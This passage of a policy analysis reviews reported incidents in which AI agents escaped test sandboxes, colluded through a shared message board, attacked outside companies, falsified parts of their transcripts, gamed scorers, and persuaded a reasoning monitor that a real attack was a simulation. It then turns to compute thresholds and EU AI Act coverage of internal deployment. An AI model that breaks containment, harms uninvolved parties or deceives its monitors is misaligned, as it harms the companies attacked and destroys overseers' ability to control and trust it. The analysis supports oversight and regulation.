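Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents active on it during the attack, over 90% quickly joined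 in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed much of this danger.

The two investigations differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, which is much less alarming than a secret plan to gain power, but that goal still led hundreds of them to attack a company unconnected to the test.

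The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the records are reliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. A regulator investigating a similar incident would want records that the agents couldn't alter.

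Wijk and colleagues took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened earlier in training and later in its own systems.

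That account contains some of the best evidence for oversight during training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that required files it couldn't reach, and tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. The attempt failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. OpenAI later found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more often as one of the research model's training runs went on. Some of this probing had earned a reward, which could have encouraged more of it.

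OpenAI also had warnings during testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. It took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

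Better monitoring alone might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's monitoring did raise alarms. The incident responders didn't understand how significant the message board was, and no rule required them to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, it linked the breach to its agents while investigating an alert about agents attacking its own research systems. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

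### One fault in several companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Within two days it had found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth, dating from January, in records the first search had missed. In all four, a Claude model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

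The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. It published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded the target was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

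None of the organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without knowing what an earlier checkpoint had done. Pre-release reviewers can consider only what someone has found, and here the evidence was in test records that nobody had properly searched.

Google's case involved the same testing contractor, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini used basic methods to enter three companies' systems in May, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no information. Irregular says it told the AI companies in late July. Google decided it didn't need to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini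 AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), but confirmed the incidents on 18 September.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases from Irregular's tests, and Irregular attributes these cases to one issue. These OpenAI cases are separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional company in one exercise was accidentally given a real company's domain name, and that models considered attacking the real company in only a small fraction of cases. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that people mistook a problem at one supplier for four companies losing control of their models.

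This is a fair objection to counting the disclosures as four independent pieces of evidence, but it is less convincing as a full explanation. In July, Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but it revised this view after further tests. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued to attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the first three incidents partly to the models' recklessness and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

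The most reassuring result, that Anthropic's research model stopped attacking, may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from points in its transcript, it usually carried on. Three incidents are also too few to show that Gemini would reliably stop.

### Open internet access by design

AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

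Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and went beyond the test's limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run, so it went beyond the limits in 1 of its 35 runs, or about 3%. Anthropic's first search found 6 such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The gap partly reflects differences in the models, tasks and internet access, so none of these figures is a general rate of dangerous behaviour.

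In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. This resembles the cooperation at OpenAI, though on a much smaller scale.

Some of AISI's tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution, which may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. But agents also crossed the limits when they had everything they needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions identified which networks were part of the exercise. AISI couldn't yet say when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

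The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance. AISI staff must now actively justify internet access, a requirement close to Sharkey and colleagues' rule on expanding affordances.

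### Missing safeguards and harm after release

Customers don't normally receive models in the condition these tests used. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions from its coding product could reduce attacks on systems outside the task by more than 99%. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

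These results are good reasons not to assume that a released model would behave the same way. They also suggest that a model can be more dangerous before release than after, because developers often remove safeguards for research. OpenAI acknowledges that its training and testing often lack the protections it gives customers. One possible remedy is a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that a new monitor of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that the situation was a simulation.

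Some of the models were, or became, commercial products. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol with more safeguards, and Anthropic says its "production models" took harmful actions. In these cases the danger came from what testers asked a model to do, what it could access and which protections they had removed. A law that only added stricter duties for unreleased models would miss a released model that someone tests in the same way.

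The reported damage was also limited. The agents at Hugging Face ran commands on 41 of the company's production server workers and obtained private data. This was a serious breach, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no further incident that was similarly severe or worse. That is fairly strong evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic, although its first search had missed one.

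Meanwhile, people continue to misuse AI products that are already available. The sexual images that Solaiman and colleagues describe came from image generators anyone could use. Google says it identified attackers using a previously unknown software flaw, which it believes they exploited with AI's help. They planned a large attack, which Google may have prevented. Google didn't name the model, so the case is only indirect evidence about the danger of releasing one.

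Limited release creates its own risks, including unauthorised access. Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that in April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, days after the company had given the model only to selected organisations.

These cases don't show whether more harm happens before or after release. A scam or a fake image may never be traced to a particular model, and a company may not search its old test records. But the cases do show that harm before release is not negligible, which is enough to reject a rule that ignores everything before that point.

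### Why more testing isn't enough

Companies ran most of these tests to decide which safeguards a model would need before release. A law requiring more testing would therefore create more chances for this kind of accident, unless it also set standards for containing the models. Requiring a risk assessment before a large training run might not prevent these accidents, because an assessor looking at compute and expected capabilities might never examine the test network.

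An audit of affordances would have helped more in some cases than in others. In the tests that Irregular built, an auditor could have found the internet connection by trying to use it. At OpenAI, the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which an auditor might well have missed. But they could still have asked why so many supposedly isolated agents shared a service, or required OpenAI to stop after it lost control of that service on 5 July.

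Responsibility is also harder to assign when several organisations take part. Anthropic ran its models in exercises that a contractor had built, and the two misunderstood each other about internet access. AISI is a government body that tests companies' models. A law that covered only a developer's use of its own models might not apply to a contractor or a public tester, so legislation would need to specify who is responsible for containment.

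### Evidence from ordinary use inside companies

The incidents are weaker evidence about internal deployment, because the agents were being tested or trained rather than doing everyday work for the company's staff, such as maintaining its software. An employee's coding agent may have more access to valuable systems than an agent in a test, but it usually has a less aggressive task and may have more safeguards.

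Staff can use a model for months before its public release, as they did with GPT-4 and Mythos. An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 was already capable enough to attack real systems in January. But the length of internal use is weak evidence of the danger unless we also know how many people used the model and what it could access.

In METR's May 2026 report on risks from unreleased models, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. About 25 of the 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour that METR analysed involved deception, and in five of them the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. The summary attributes the cheating to training that rewards results more than honest effort.

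The 44 incidents make the Hugging Face attack look less isolated, since agents in both cheated on hard tasks and tried to hide it. But cheating on a task is much less serious than breaking into another company. The incidents also can't show how common deception is, because they are a collection of known problems rather than a random sample of what agents did.

METR now wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR of the company's four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods.

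## Does training compute still show which models need oversight?

A law can make a developer prevent or report such incidents only if it covers the developer or the model. The EU, California and New York decide coverage largely by training compute. They set their thresholds when developers improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs. Developers can now get much more capability from the same compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year fall below the states' threshold.

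### What the EU and the states count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10^25 operations. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that exceeding this threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be classified this way. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Act counts cumulative compute. According to its preamble, this includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (AI-generated training examples), if these are meant to improve the model before deployment.

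California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for reporting. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more compute than this. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and it doesn't let officials designate a model below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's.

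Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and then improves it in three rounds of 1.2 × 10^25 each. The total is 9.4 × 10^25 after two rounds and 1.06 × 10^26 after the third. The third round brings the model under California's definition, although no single step exceeds the 10^26 threshold. The total would have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 about a seventh of the way through pre-training.

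Neither threshold counts the compute that customers use when they run the finished model.

### More capability without a larger pre-training run

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) warned that training compute might soon fail to show which models need oversight. Both papers followed news reports that the leading companies' latest large pre-training runs had disappointed them. Caputo's "pretraining frontier" is the most that developers could achieve by scaling up pre-training alone. If many companies reached that limit and then competed by other means, regulators would have more developers to watch, and training compute would no longer identify the most capable models.

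Ord concentrated on inference compute and gave a rule of thumb for comparing it with pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Using 10,000 times the usual inference compute is an increase of four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Under the rule, this is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations would therefore perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The studies behind the rule suggest a multiplier anywhere from 0.5 to 1, which gives a range of 10^26 to 10^28. Even at the low end, a model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold compute would perform like one trained at California's threshold.

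Ord acknowledges that the rule has limits. With many methods of using extra inference, more compute stops helping after a certain point. The gains are greatest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A user who needs 10,000 times the compute for each task can also afford far fewer tasks. That would protect the public fairly well against mass misuse, but not against a single valuable attack by someone willing to pay for it.

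Distillation avoids much of that cost by training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Consider a student model with 32 billion parameters, pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked answers of 10,000 tokens each adds only

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 1.9 × 10^18 operations,

or less than a millionth of the total. Counting synthetic data makes almost no difference here, because a teacher model with a trillion parameters could write those answers with about 2 × 10^19 operations. A law would have to count some of the teacher's own training or cover distilled models directly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, did the latter for models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

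A developer can also repeat the process. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. At each stage, it used a long search to find better moves than its network would choose alone, then trained the network to predict those moves without the search. The improved network made the next search stronger. If a language model developer repeated the process on one model, its compute total under California's rules would keep rising, but if the developer trained a fresh model on the final outputs, the count would arguably restart at zero.

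Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show the effect of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models' scores on an index of general capability with their pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

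These figures are strong evidence against judging a model by its pre-training alone, but weaker evidence against the legal thresholds, which also count reinforcement learning. A direct test of the thresholds would require knowing how much compute OpenAI used to turn a base model into o1, which the comparison doesn't include.

Large training runs have also continued. According to Our World in Data, a research publisher that uses estimates from the institute Epoch AI, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Its highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. Caputo and Ord both left open whether pre-training would keep growing. They were right that other methods would become important, but at some companies those methods have supplemented large runs rather than replacing them.

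### The falling cost of a given capability

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves with better data, network designs and training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their estimate is that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability costs 10^26 operations today, then it will cost

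10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, and

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms become more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports SB 53, uses an older figure in which efficiency doubles every 16 months. Anthropic's policy on automated research gives an example of a normal year in which algorithms become three times as efficient.

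| Rate of improvement | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | About 4.4 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 2.1 years |
| Sixfold a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 1.3 years |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls at the slowest rate, a legislature could revise its threshold every few years without falling far behind. At the fastest rate, the compute needed for a capability that only just qualified for oversight in California would fall below the EU's threshold in less than 16 months.

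The sixfold estimate is an average across many kinds of task, so the compute needed for a particular ability, such as helping with biological weapons, might fall faster or more slowly. The estimate also describes the compute needed to match an earlier model. Reaching a new level of ability first may still take an enormous training run, because the leading developers combine better algorithms with more compute.

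Greater efficiency lets capable models stay under a fixed threshold, while cheaper hardware pushes more models over it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. A regulator could therefore have far more models to supervise and still miss some that need oversight.

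### What Anthropic's disclosure means for California and New York

Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that in many cases they "used considerably less." *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. If it did not, reinforcement learning might have taken many of the models over the threshold.

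On those numbers, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California's definition, however capable they are. The law could still cover Anthropic, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. One of the company's other 2026 models could be above it, and a reply to backslashN's post argues that its largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, may well be. Kaplan's statement also covers only models released in 2026, and a model that Anthropic never released, or only began to train, would count too.

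If Anthropic has one qualifying model, California's company-wide duties apply to it. The duties attached to each frontier model do not automatically extend to Anthropic's smaller models, even if one of them is the best available at some task. If Anthropic had no qualifying model, neither kind of duty would apply, whatever its revenue, because California's revenue test only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers. A company could in principle earn billions of dollars from highly capable models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and remain outside the law.

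The EU is in a better position because its threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, so it would cover a Claude model trained with, for example, 4 × 10^25. Kaplan didn't say how much less "considerably less" was, so some models may not exceed 10^25, but the Commission could still designate one that didn't.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check compute. Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. The LessWrong commenter had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of the Opus 4 models and had to revise that downwards. Compute is hard to estimate partly because chips can perform more operations per second with less precise numbers. California counts each operation equally, whatever its precision, so two runs on the same chips for the same time can have quite different totals. According to Our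 World in Data, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU also has a compute rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company generally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, though this criterion is indicative. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure may instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

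If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company modifying it would have to use more than 10^25 to take on duties meant for the original developer. Hardly any company that adapts a model for its own customers uses this much, so the rule spares thousands of small firms. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar threshold. It would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations (30% of the main threshold) and cost more than $10 million.

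The weakness is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. UL2R, the fine-tuning method that Sharkey and colleagues cited in 2023, is an early example. In 2022 its developers at Google trained the language model PaLM further, using between 0.1% and 1% of the pre-training compute. They used a different mix of exercises, which included filling in missing passages of various lengths as well as continuing a text. The largest version then matched the original's performance with roughly half the total compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the same share would be 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 operations. The one-third rule would cover only modifications at least 33 times larger.

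UL2R is now dated, and it improved general benchmark performance, which doesn't establish that a model had become dangerous. With the same share of the original training compute, a modifier today might achieve more by distilling a reasoning model, or less because the original developer has already made the easy improvements. Either way, the fraction of compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. It works better for excluding businesses that a regulator has no time to supervise, but some of those businesses may have removed a model's safeguards with very little compute.

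### Compute as a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually claim less for them than critics suppose. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended compute as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, not as a way to settle which safeguards a model needs. They also said regulators should update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

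Compute is still as simple and objective a filter as Anderljung and colleagues found it in 2023, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately failing a test. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists similar qualities for California's Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the law's definitions each year. The definitions should preferably let developers determine before training whether the law covers them, be simple to apply, and allow outsiders to verify the result. A capability test does badly on the first two criteria. Compute does well on both, and could satisfy the third if developers had to keep records that a regulator could inspect.

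Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his figures on Claude, because a company may use huge amounts of compute on experiments that find better training methods and then need fairly little to train the model it sells. A trigger based on the developer's spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would count those experiments, which a threshold for each model leaves out.

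### Proposed repairs

The easiest change is to lower the threshold. A US law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would probably cover many of the Claude models that state laws miss. After Amodei called for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold at this level. He argued that it lies about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Lawmakers could address much of this objection by keeping a revenue test for the expensive duties. Keeping the threshold near the largest runs would still miss some frontier models, since Anthropic has advanced the frontier with much smaller runs.

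For the same reason, a threshold that moves with the largest training run would do little good. Kumar and Manning considered covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, and expected this to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold today would be 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same as California's. The next record run would raise the threshold further, while efficiency gains reduced the compute needed to train a model with any given dangerous capability.

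California once considered a better way to account for rising efficiency. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, that threshold would now be about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. Legislators later narrowed the bill by replacing this clause with a condition that training cost more than $100 million. The clause would have been harder to apply, because few if any models had reached 10^26 operations in 2024 and developers would have had to guess how such a model would have performed.

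Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 operations of pre-training, plus those above a lower figure such as 10^24 if post-training has taught them to benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits this is more complex. Since developers now train most leading models to reason at length, the second part would cover so many of them that it would work almost like a simple threshold of 10^24. Adding inference compute to the total would be even harder, because a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it.

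OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pre-training loss as one basis for common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss captures improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan objects that it ignores reinforcement learning and that developers can change the number by choosing different training data or test formats. He also argues that a limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the values. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are more directly related to the danger than compute is, but using them brings back the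 problems of capability testing.

Caputo would have regulators monitor other inputs, such as data, inference compute and new algorithms, and assess similar models as a group. He warns that a government able to monitor all this in detail could abuse that power. A November 2026 report for California's governor recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If some duties applied to everyone, less would depend on the compute threshold, but those duties would have to be light enough for a start-up with a small model to meet.

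*Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing models while they run, finds that researchers are converging on the view that training compute is useful as a first screen but not enough on its own. A law could use it this way. Developers would file a short notice, with a few standard test results, for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The regulator would use the notices to decide which models needed more oversight, and could also review a smaller model when it had reason to. If each notice took two days to review, even 306 models would require 612 working days, or less than three years of one official's time.

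## How far EU and US law reaches before release

A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold still needs to know when its duties begin. The EU AI Act defines this using terms from product law, but lawyers disagree about whether those terms cover a model that only the developer's staff use. California's and New York's laws explicitly mention internal use, but mostly require developers to assess and report its risks.

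### When the EU AI Act begins to apply

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, it lists only placing on the market. In both cases, the provider can be based anywhere in the world.

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union".

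Suppose a company in San Francisco gives a new coding agent to its engineers in Dublin. The agent is an AI system, and the engineers' work with it looks very much like the company's own use of it in the EU. But the AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to the model inside the agent, and Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting a model into service.

Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the EU's AI Act, may close this gap. Under it, if a company builds its own model into its own system and then puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On that basis, the company placed its model on the market when it gave the agent to its engineers, before any customer could use it.

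### The argument that the Act covers internal use

Pistillo develops this argument in the most detail in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (May 2026). He calls the question open but concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment.

His preferred argument has three steps. First, a company that lets its staff in the EU use an AI system puts that system into service for its own use. Second, companies rarely use a frontier model outside a system that gives it tools, permissions and access to data. Third, under Recital 97, putting that system into service places the model on the market. On this argument, the only models outside the Act would be those that nobody has built into a working system, and such models can do little for the company.

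Two other provisions could apply to the system. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, and the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. That definition does not exclude the company that built the system. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. The Act could therefore cover the company if the engineers in Dublin used the agent's research results, even if the agent ran only in San Francisco.

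Pistillo also considers a bolder argument, that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation extends the term to goods that a trader uses in its own business. He finds this argument less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

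His last argument is about the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems except those built on general-purpose models, it would apply to a company's narrow office software but not to its most capable research agent, which would be a strange result for a law meant to address systemic risk. But Pistillo notes that other lawyers regard the duties for general-purpose models as a lighter version of those for systems, so legislators may have accepted less coverage.

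Kwon and Casper interpret the provisions in much the same way, but they warn that nobody has yet tested the key boundaries. Andrš (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a legal article prompted by the role of OpenAI's unreleased research model in the attack on Hugging Face. Andrš argues that companies can't assume a model falls outside the Act just because they keep it in-house.

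### The argument for a narrower reading

The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which includes "putting into service" for systems but not for general-purpose models. A court could reasonably assume the drafters left it out deliberately. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An agent that helps to build its own successor might fall under that exclusion, however capable it is.

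Pistillo replies that, under Recital 97, the model counts as already on the market once the company puts the agent into service, so the exclusion no longer applies. But this assumes that the model is a general-purpose model, and a model covered by the exclusion isn't one. The exclusion is narrower in the recital than in the article, covering only models whose *sole* purpose is research, development and prototyping. If a court followed the recital, a company that also used its agent for ordinary software maintenance would lose the exclusion.

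A recital has less legal force than an article. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital may help explain a rule, and Pistillo relies on this when he uses Recital 97. Elsewhere he argues that a different recital can't override the text of an article, and a company could use the same argument against him. The question is therefore whether Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or adds a case that Article 2(1)(a) left out. The first reading is plausible because the definition in Article 3(9) is broad, but a court could adopt either.

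Recital 97 also contains the best evidence for the narrow reading. It provides that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil says the Act generally doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, subject to these two conditions. Weil also advises US providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts.

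The exception applies only if both conditions hold. The Act wouldn't cover the company if its agent only tidied internal notes. It probably would if the agent kept the company's public chatbot running, which is essential to a product, or decided which job applicants to interview, which affects people's rights. So even Weil's reading doesn't exempt all internal use.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support this middle position. According to the law firm Freshfields, most of their examples of placing a model on the market involve customers, such as offering the model through a programming interface, a cloud service or an app, but one is using the model for internal processes. Pistillo takes this example as support for his broad interpretation, but it is better evidence for the conditional rule that Weil describes, because the guidelines and Recital 97 have to be read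 together.

AI research is the hardest case under this rule. If an agent designs experiments for the next model, the company could argue that people could have done the work, and that the resulting product doesn't exist yet. This argument weakens as the agent does more. A company would struggle to call its agents inessential if they write nearly all the code for its commercial models.

### The exemptions for research and testing

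Even if the Act covers internal use, two exemptions could exclude some of it. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

Pistillo considers the scientific exemption narrow because it covers only models that a developer built specifically for science and uses for nothing else. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used for research remain under the Act. It also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the result enters service or reaches the market.

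The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, where the two kinds differ in scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Product-oriented research includes developing a product and testing how to manufacture it in a pilot plant or at full scale.

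Applied to AI, these tests would exempt model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave, for instance by hiding a goal, in order to study the behaviour. They would also exempt a small model built to study how neural networks represent ideas. Research into using chips more efficiently or fixing faults in training would count as product-oriented, because it improves what the company sells.

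Neither test is easy to apply to AI. Scale is a poor guide because some pure science is enormous. One Large Hadron Collider experiment's paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is hard to judge because a discovery about how neural networks learn may become the basis of the next product. Scientific research also covers much more under the EU's data protection law than under REACH, including technological development, applied research and privately funded work. Nothing in the AI Act clearly prevents a company from citing that law instead.

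Even under the broadest definition of science, though, a company would struggle to claim this exemption for a general-purpose model that it also sells. The testing exemption in Article 2(8) is more useful to frontier developers. Pistillo thinks it ends when internal deployment begins, but he finds it unclear whether it covers all of pre-training and post-training or only some of each.

The testing exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. A developer could argue that the exemption still applies because it never planned a real-world test. A regulator could answer that the test affected real companies, whatever the developer had planned. The developer's argument would be harder to make if the test deliberately included internet access, as AISI's did,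 than if someone left a connection open by mistake.

The table applies both readings to some typical cases. It uses the strictest version of the narrow reading, under which a company's duties for a model start only when it offers the model to others.

| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Dublin use a new agent every day | The Act covers the agent and its model | The Act covers the agent at most |
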